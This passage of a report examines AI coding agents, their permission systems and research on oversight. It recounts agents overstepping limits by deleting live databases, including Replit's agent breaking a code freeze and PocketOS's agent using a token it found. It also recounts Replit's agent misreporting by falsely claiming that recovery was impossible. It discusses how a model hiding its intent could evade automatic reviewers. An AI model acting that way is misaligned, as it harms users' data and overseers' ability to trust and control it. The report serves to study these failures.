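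Anthropic also has evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These people were using their own systems, which answers part of the objection to the experiment. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't establish which mode is safer per session. Users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, 10,000 sessions of each kind would contain about six serious cases under manual approval and seven under auto mode.

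Outside firms have also tried to defeat auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on one firm's tests fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, because agents have caused some of their worst accidents when making such changes. Some customers already do this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads each code review that Claude writes for him before colleagues see it. Because they use manual approval only where a mistake would do serious damage, they also get few enough prompts to read each one.

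For most other work, people now see less of what the agent does. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic says auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. As at Microsoft, though, the people who chose the tool may have been more productive anyway. If the increase is real, it adds to the queue for code review.

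### When the request is vague

The dangerous commands in the tester experiment looked dangerous, but often a command is ordinary and only its target is wrong. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this in November 2026 with the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code (from the Chinese Qwen team). They gave each agent 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, in which the request left some limits unstated. In one, the user asked the agent to remove old files from a range of tickets, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

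| Automatic checker | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 31% | 20% |

With the original requests, the checkers blocked permitted and forbidden actions at rates too similar to show that they could distinguish between the two. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A more capable checking model did not reliably help, because it also lacked this information.

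Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying whose objects the agent could change and in which part of the system. The checkers approved far fewer forbidden actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, none of the three attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94%.

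The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, and the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than what a busy programmer would write. Claude Code's 54% is also based on only 24 actions. It is compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment because the two studies measured different abilities, and a classifier can recognise a destructive command without information about which files belong to a colleague.

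The strongest reason to keep people involved is that the person who made a request often knows what the agent is allowed to do. Anthropic's experiment could not test this because the testers had no projects of their own. But people can use this knowledge better when writing the request than when answering a long series of approval prompts. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents ask for clarification when the limits are unclear, but auto mode discourages agents from stopping to ask.

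The study also measured the effect of withholding command results from a checker, as Anthropic does with its classifier. Yang and colleagues ran nine models through the same checking procedure, with the limits stated in each request. The checkers approved 60% of the forbidden job cancellations when they could not see earlier results and 4% when they could. Those results contained no planted text, so the experiment measured the benefit of including them but not the risk that led Anthropic to leave them out.

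### How OpenAI's Codex handles approval

OpenAI also replaced many human approvals with a second model, but it relies more on a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs without network access by default and that the operating system limits which files it can touch, usually to the current project. Claude Code has an optional sandbox too, but Anthropic found that it takes a lot of configuration and interferes with tasks that need network access.

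A separate setting determines when Codex asks for approval. OpenAI's documentation lists three common choices: before any command outside a trusted set, only when Codex needs to leave the sandbox, or never. Another setting determines who answers these requests. A person does by default, but the user can assign them to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same whoever answers.

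| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only actions, edits inside the project and whatever the user's rules allow | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| Information for the reviewer | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also shortened results, and the reviewer can look things up |
| After a refusal | The agent tries another way; prompts return after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user; repeated refusals stop the run |
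| Who decides by default | The classifier | A person |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permits 9,280. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approves 713 of these and refuses seven, and in four of the refused cases the agent finds a safer way to continue. Only three of the 10,000 actions end with a question to the user. Most of the reduction in prompts therefore comes from the sandbox, before any model has to judge an action.

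In tests, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and refused 90.3% of invented overeager actions. It approves an even larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic's comparable figure of 83% comes from real cases, and invented ones may be easier to spot, so the two refusal rates are not a fair comparison of the products.

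OpenAI had seen the same habits as Anthropic. A "sizable minority" of its internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". OpenAI now requires its staff to keep Codex in the sandbox and limits network access to expected destinations, according to its *Running Codex safely*. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone there uses auto mode.

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even when the reviewer makes a mistake, as long as the agent stays inside it. But the reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, and it can still approve a harmful request to leave. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against relying on automatic review to stop a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could do harm inside the sandbox or make a dangerous request look routine. Anthropic's classifier can block a harmful action regardless of the agent's intent, but it doesn't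 receive the agent's reasoning, so it would also miss a plan whose steps each look harmless. Both companies say catching such behavior would require a separate system that monitors the model's reasoning.

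## The deleted database at Replit and similar accidents

Approval checks and sandboxes exist because agents sometimes damage systems that people depend on. The best-known case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a website where people build apps by describing what they want to a coding agent. The agent deleted a user's live database, which held his real data, after he had told it to change nothing. Three later accidents, at Amazon, an online course platform and a start-up that makes car-rental software, had similar causes, and in all four cases the agent had more access than it needed.

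### What happened at Replit

Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had asked for a front end (the part of an app that users see) for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post that quotes Fast Company.

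Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and SFist (2025) mentions an instruction to show every proposed change before making it. But the agent kept changing code. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that erased the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

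The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. Both statements were false. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. Both accounts would be right if Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described this feature as covering database changes.

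SaaStr calls the false answer deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have guessed. Missing documentation is a weaker explanation for the fake reports and user data that the agent also produced, according to SFist.

The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account based on the conversation, and this one had just been wrong about something much easier to check. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts, and The Stack doubts that such a new project should be called "production". But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

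### The safeguards that were missing

| What went wrong | Missing safeguard | What Replit changed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent built and tested the app on live data | Separate test and live databases | Every app now has one of each |
| The agent was able to delete live records | Limited credentials | The agent can read a copy of the live data but can't change the original |
| The freeze was only a typed instruction | Approval that software enforces | A planning mode that changes nothing, and approval before database changes go live |
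| Lemkin believed that the data was gone | A backup that someone had tried restoring | One-click restore, and documentation that the agent can read |

Either of the first two safeguards would have prevented the deletion, and the third would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse it. The freeze failed because Replit had no way to enforce it. A chat instruction is only part of the model's input, and the agent can still delete a table even if the instruction is repeated in capitals. SaaStr doubts that even the planning mode is a true freeze.

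Replit introduced separate databases within days, according to HackerNoon. However, some older apps that users had made by copying another app could still share a database with the original until 8 June 2026, when Replit shut down the shared databases.

Under the new arrangement, the agent can still affect the live data in one way. If it removes a column from the test database, publishing the app removes that column from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could destroy data, offers a trial run on a copy and waits for the user's approval. If the user overlooks a question about a renamed column, the data in it is lost. The protection again depends on someone reading a prompt, but this prompt appears when the user publishes database changes, not dozens of times an hour.

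Replit also keeps a database for seven days after it is removed. That would not have helped Lemkin, who lost records inside a database that still existed. To recover such records, users need the rollback feature, whose saved states now include connected databases, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Crane, described what followed in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.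 It looked for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

Railway's ordinary backups disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway had recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full.

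Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses, and wrote that every Railway token had full power over everything. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that users could create tokens restricted to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the setup page did not make this choice obvious. A token restricted to the staging environment would probably have prevented the accident. But a token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the site's data, so Crane's request for tokens that allow only certain actions seems reasonable.

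The agent later listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane presents the list as a confession. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, a version control program, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a Git command, so the rule did not strictly cover the agent's most destructive action. Written rules will always have such gaps, because no one can list every way to lose data.

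Railway's website already let people undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletions by programs took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for programs. The delay allows recovery even if nobody reads a prompt, as long as someone notices the loss within that period. Customers may still be without service until the deletion is undone.

### A plan that nobody read

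Early in 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the live system of DataTalks.Club, the course platform he runs, while moving a second website to Amazon's cloud. He describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He wanted the two sites to share infrastructure to save money. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Code advised against this, but he overruled it.

Grigorev used Terraform, a program that can create or destroy a whole set of servers and databases. Its "plan" command lists the changes it would make, so a person can read them before "apply" carries them out. Grigorev let Claude Code run both commands without reading the plan himself, according to a passage from his post in a discussion that dsr12 (2026) started. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on his new laptop. Claude Code wiped the platform along with its database and snapshots, which held two and a half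 years of records. Grigorev later recovered the database.

### The dispute over Kiro at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. The newspaper's four unnamed sources said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as staff and had not needed the usual approval, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

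Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

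The two accounts of the December interruption conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. The access settings made the deletion possible, but the agent still decided to do it. Amazon argues, correctly, that any tool or person with those permissions could have done the same damage, but an engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it of blame, while outsiders can't question the newspaper's sources. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that a missing approval mattered as well as the settings.

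| Safeguard | AWS, December 2025 | DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Unclear | The live site shared infrastructure with a new one | Yes, but one token opened both |
| Limited credentials | No | No | No |
| Required approval | No, according to the newspaper's sources | A step for it existed, but nobody read the plan | No |
| Working backups | Unclear | The agent deleted the snapshots too | Railway had a copy, but took until Monday to restore the data |

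### Four causes

Misread instructions are the least convincing explanation for these accidents. Lemkin's instruction to freeze changes was clear, and nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. By its own account, that agent wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data. More precise requests helped a great deal in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but users are unlikely to correct an agent's mistake about a system if they don't know the agent has made it.

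PocketOS is the clearest example of an agent doing more than it was asked, and Kiro is another if the newspaper's sources are right. In each case, the agent chose deletion as the solution to a problem. A Railway customer similarly reported that Railway's built-in agent replaced a database with an empty one when asked to analyse a connection error (johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*). This is a single unconfirmed complaint, but if accurate, it would contradict Railway's assurance that its agent submits all destructive changes for review. Claude Code's auto mode is mainly designed to stop agents from doing more than they were asked.

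Excessive access contributed to all four accidents, and it is the cause people can most easily remove in advance. If an agent can't delete the live data, people don't need to predict whether it will try to. Restricting access takes extra setup, and it leaves agents able to do less useful work without help.

Limiting an agent's access does not protect against a person acting on its bad advice. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company's AI initiatives were blamed in internal documents. Amazon answered that AI-written code had caused none of the failures and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

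The accident at DataTalks.Club was the only one whose immediate cause was a person approving without reading. An approval step still might not have prevented the accident at PocketOS, because of approval fatigue. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests a text message, an email or typing the volume's name. An agent could type the name, so a text message or email to a person is the stronger safeguard.

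### How often such accidents happen

One accident can prove that a failure is possible. The Replit case showed that a clear instruction is not enough to protect a live database. A single case can also show that a particular safeguard would have worked. Here, denying the agent access to the live data would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent's reasons.

The number of accidents does not give a rate without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. That would be about one accident in 5,000 runs if agents had run a million times with access to live systems, but about one in five million if they had run a billion times.

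The number of accidents is uncertain as well. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev published their own accounts, and the Kiro case became public through unnamed sources, so other companies have probably had accidents that outsiders don't know about. Public collections of accidents have the same limits. The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit says the agent "reportedly" deleted the data, and its Kiro entry lists press reports next to Amazon's denial. Sudden deletions also attract more attention than errors that an agent slowly adds to a database.

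The cases can't show whether agents are more dangerous than people, who also delete live databases. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that, a company would have to count accidents and near misses by agents and by people doing similar work with similar access. The dates don't show a trend either. The 2026 accidents involved newer models, but far more people were using agents by then.

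A company's own clean record is limited evidence of safety. A team that has run 3,000 tasks without an accident can be 95% confident only that its accident rate is below about one in 1,000. Even if the true rate were one in 100,000, a company running 1,000 tasks a day would average one accident every 100 days.

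## Whether people still understand, maintain and review the code

Restricted access and backups limit the damage from a bad command, but they don't help when a reviewer approves faulty code. The reviewer has to understand the code to catch the fault. Programmers have mostly learned to do this by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, and they now leave much of that work to assistants.

### A trial of learning with and without AI

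Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much people learn when an assistant helps them with something new. They recruited 52 developers for a trial at Anthropic. The developers used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code that programmers build on) for running several jobs at the same time. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, including a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run.

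Half of the 52 participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which saw their code and would write the full answer if asked. All 52 then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand Trio's main concepts, because Shen and Tamkin consider these the skills people most need for supervising AI-written code.

It was hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it. In the second, about 25% did, despite a clear warning. For the main trial, Shen and Tamkin switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording, so they could check for AI use.

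The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's summary of the trial gives average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. With so few participants, the true gap in scores could be from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

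The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. People without AI ran into more errors and fixed them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to debug. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so the problem does not seem limited to beginners.

Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant:

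| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
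| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. Asking for explanations may therefore protect learning without adding much time. But people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able from the start. Shen and Tamkin also defined these groups afterwards, from the recordings, and some contain only two or three people.

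The quiz came right after the task, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap lasts. The instructions to work as fast as possible may also have led people to delegate more than they would when learning a tool for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant, because people can use them with less thought. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it because no participants used an agent.

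### Code that someone else has to change

Even a reviewer who knows a library well will struggle with code that is hard to follow. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for the next person to change.

In the first phase of an experiment in late 2024, volunteers, nearly all professional developers, were asked to add a feature to a small recipe-search website written in Java. They submitted 76 working versions, 39 of them written with AI. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI.

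In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. This is weak evidence of a speedup, because only people who already preferred to work with AI used it. The second phase was a randomised trial and gives better evidence:

| Result of the second phase | Starting from AI-assisted code | Starting from other code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth score, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
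| Median share of lines that the tests run | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. CodeHealth is an automatic score of how easy code is to work with, made by CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

Borg and colleagues conclude that they can rule out only large effects. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The participants also differed widely on when the work was good enough, with one finishing in under half an hour and another spending 13 hours.

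Most of the AI users in the trial worked with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and none handed the whole job to an agent. The website was small enough for a newcomer to understand in an afternoon, and Borg and colleagues did not examine security. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about code that a developer wrote with an assistant's help, but it has little bearing on a large feature that an agent wrote and nobody read.

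An average quality score can also miss how much code someone will have to maintain. One participant, who pushed the AI as far as possible, added 10,788 lines to a program of about 2,500, making it more than five times as long. Roughly 90% of the new lines were comments, tests and a large library for styling web pages. The result had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase.

### Open-source projects after they adopt agents

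The effects of extra code may take months to appear. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) followed open-source GitHub projects month by month and compared those that adopted coding agents with similar projects that had not yet done so. It separated projects with no earlier sign of AI use from those already using an AI code editor such as Cursor.

| Average change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI tool (401 projects) | AI editor already in use (117 projects) |
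|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Complexity here is a score that rises with features that make code hard to follow, such as conditions inside other conditions. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for the size of each project, so the volume of code is unlikely to explain the increase. Borg and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted Cursor. It also found an increase in output, followed by more warnings and greater complexity.

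Whether the early gains faded depended on the project. In projects where the agent was the first AI tool, lines added roughly tripled in the month of adoption and were still 49–109% above the expected level over the next six months. Projects that already used an AI editor made 16–28% more commits at first, but 35% fewer than expected by the sixth month. The complexity remained in both groups. Most of these drawbacks would not have been visible to a team that judged its agent by the first month's output.

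The data do not prove that agents caused all of this. In the projects with AI editors, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent arrived, which Agarwal and colleagues call concerning. Developers on some of the projects with "no earlier AI tool" may have used one without leaving a trace. A warning also marks only a possible fault, and nobody measured whether people took longer to change the more complex code.

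These results are compatible with the maintainability trial. Borg's participants each added one feature over a few hours. An increase in complexity too small to notice in one feature could become a burden after hundreds of features.

### Security flaws in code that works

Suppose an agent adds an order-history page to the online shop. Each customer sees the right orders and all the tests pass. But anyone who changes the order number in the web address can read a stranger's order, because the agent's code doesn't check whether the order belongs to the person requesting it.

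In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents leave such holes. They built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, they removed the code that had contained the flaw and had an agent write a replacement from a description of what the code should do. The description never mentioned security. Separate hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether it withstood attacks.

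The six agents produced working code for 74–91% of the tasks, but code that also withstood the attacks for only 16–25%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that did both, at 25.1%.

Wu and colleagues chose places in code where someone had already made a serious mistake, and they favoured difficult ones, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. The benchmark also cannot show that agents are worse than people, because the original programmers had left a flaw in each place. It does show that, in places like these, passing functional tests is almost no evidence that code is secure. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was tested and also helped write the tasks. This does not seem to have given Qwen an advantage, since it ranked in the middle.

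Wu and colleagues repeated the tasks with four of the agents and added a one-sentence reminder to write secure code. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and by about 16 percentage points for two others. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, barely improved.

The agents were best at avoiding mistakes that a careful programmer can prevent while writing the code, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They almost never prevented information leaks, even with the reminder, because doing so requires knowing which data each user may see. In the shop, someone has to tell the agent that customers may see only their own orders, or notice in review that the check is missing.

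Agents also copy flaws that are already in a codebase. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower when the existing code was unsafe. All five agents did worse, including newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If a reviewer misses a flaw, agents can therefore repeat it in later code.

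The same agents were better at finding these flaws than at avoiding them. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. That is a good reason to have an AI system review every change, though a person would still have to find the flaw in the other 30% of cases. The agents reviewed only code that was known to be flawed, so the figure does not show how often they would raise false alarms on sound code.

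### How developers write, test and review

People might also become careless as they get used to agents. Awan (2026) looked for this in the records of 669 developers in 103 open-source projects, before and after agents began contributing. The study compared them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity.

After agents arrived, the descriptions developers attached to their pull requests became 76.8% longer. Developers also tested more by all three of the study's measures, though these increases were smaller, and their coding effort stayed about the same. The increases are the opposite of what we would expect if developers had become careless. But a longer description is only weak evidence of care, because an assistant can write one in seconds.

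After projects adopted agents, reviews became faster and less detailed, and reviewers approved changes more readily. The same thing happened in the projects without agents, so Awan attributes it to a wider change in how people develop software rather than to the agents.

AI may still have contributed to that wider change. A developer can use an assistant privately, or ask one to summarise a change before approving it, without any agent appearing in the project's records. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a large extra effect from visible agents than against an effect of AI in general. Whatever the cause, less detailed reviews give less protection when agents are submitting more of the code.

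At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviews took longer instead, perhaps because companies have stricter rules for approving changes than open-source projects do. Neither how long a review takes nor the number of comments measures how many faults the reviewer found.

### Whether expertise still matters

If agents can write and test code on their own, the person directing them might not need to know much. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Many of the security choices that agents got wrong in Wu and colleagues' benchmark were decisions about how to do something, such as how to open an uploaded file.

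The model also rated how well each person seemed to know the task, which is different from knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and spot the case it gets wrong.

A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the person's goal as reached and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. In sessions where something went wrong, verified success also rose with expertise, from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices gave up in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

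Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month, but no adjustment removes the problem that the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. If a session goes smoothly, the person may look more expert because they never had to ask a confused question. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

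The definition of success matters even more for oversight, because the accountant's script could pass its tests and count as a verified success while leaving clients' records open to anyone. The analysis is reasonable evidence that knowing the task helps people get working software from an agent, but not that people without programming skills can tell whether the software is safe.

Experts also have more to check. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from Claude, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

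### The skills that oversight requires

Supervising an agent draws on several skills, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others:

| Skill | Closest measurement | What nobody measured |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the software must do | Ratings of people's expertise in Claude Code sessions | Whether the finished code was sound |
| Understanding code and finding errors in it | A quiz after at most 35 minutes with a new library | Whether the gap lasts, and whether agents widen it |
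| Changing code that someone else wrote | The second phase of the Java trial | The same work on a large, agent-written codebase |
| Recognising security flaws | Tests of agents, not of people | How many flaws human reviewers find |
| Reviewing thoroughly | The speed and detail of open-source reviews | How many faults the reviews catch |

The learning trial is the most direct evidence of harm, because it randomly assigned who could use the assistant and tested people on skills that a reviewer uses. A developer who is new to a library can apply the lesson fairly easily by asking the assistant to explain its code, or by writing the first few programs by hand, before relying on an agent.

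The biggest gap is in the last two rows. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment with professional testers and counted how many people stopped, but none of these studies ran a similar test of code review. Researchers could plant known faults in agent-written pull requests and compare reviewers who have written most of their code through agents with reviewers who still write much of it by hand. They would need to repeat the test over several years, because many of today's senior reviewers learned to program before agents existed, and their results would be weak evidence about people who learn the job with an agent from the start.

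## Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and what it implies for research speed

At Anthropic, coding agents write most of the code, including code that helps to build their successors. In June 2026 the company published figures on how much more code its staff now produce. Research doesn't speed up by the same factor as code output, because it also takes ideas, experiments and computing power. One researcher at METR estimated that coding agents had raised each Anthropic researcher's useful work about 2.5 times. By October, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, probably mostly because of AI. However, the public can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

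### The June 2026 figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Before Claude Code's release in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The true share may be higher, because the company can't trace every line Claude wrote and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders put it at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

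The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself. It climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count.

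Some of this code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would be very unlikely to have paid for four years of an engineer's work on this, so the fixes were probably worth much less than that.

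Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In Cunningham and Whitfill's terms, this is the gain on old tasks, the smallest of their three measures, so if the estimate is right, the gain in value would be very large. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

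METR (2026) had already criticized a separate staff survey that Anthropic cited in a February 2026 risk report. METR argued that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. When Anthropic tested it on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, which makes it useful as an extra check.

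### From lines of code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what eight times as much code would mean for research. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. In his estimate, a researcher uplift of 3 is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast, including thinking and talking to colleagues, which is different from having three times as many researchers.

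The simplest version of the model treats research as a product of code and everything else:

research = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of research time that went into coding before AI. If other work stays the same and code rises M times, researcher uplift is

U = M^b

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is 2.83, because eight times the code is three doublings and each doubling multiplies research by 1.41.

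Kwa used 0.5 for coding's share of research time because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and acknowledged that a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift would be 1.87 if coding took 30% of research time and 4.29 if it took 70%. Records of how Anthropic's researchers spent their time before 2025 would narrow this range more than any refinement of the formula.

### Why substitution barely changes the answer

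The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between coding and other work. In reality, extra code might be nearly useless without more thinking to go with it, or a researcher might be able to replace careful thought with many quick experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, the number that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production. Kwa recalculated the uplift for a range of values, each time asking how much faster coding must have become for code output to rise eightfold:

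| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
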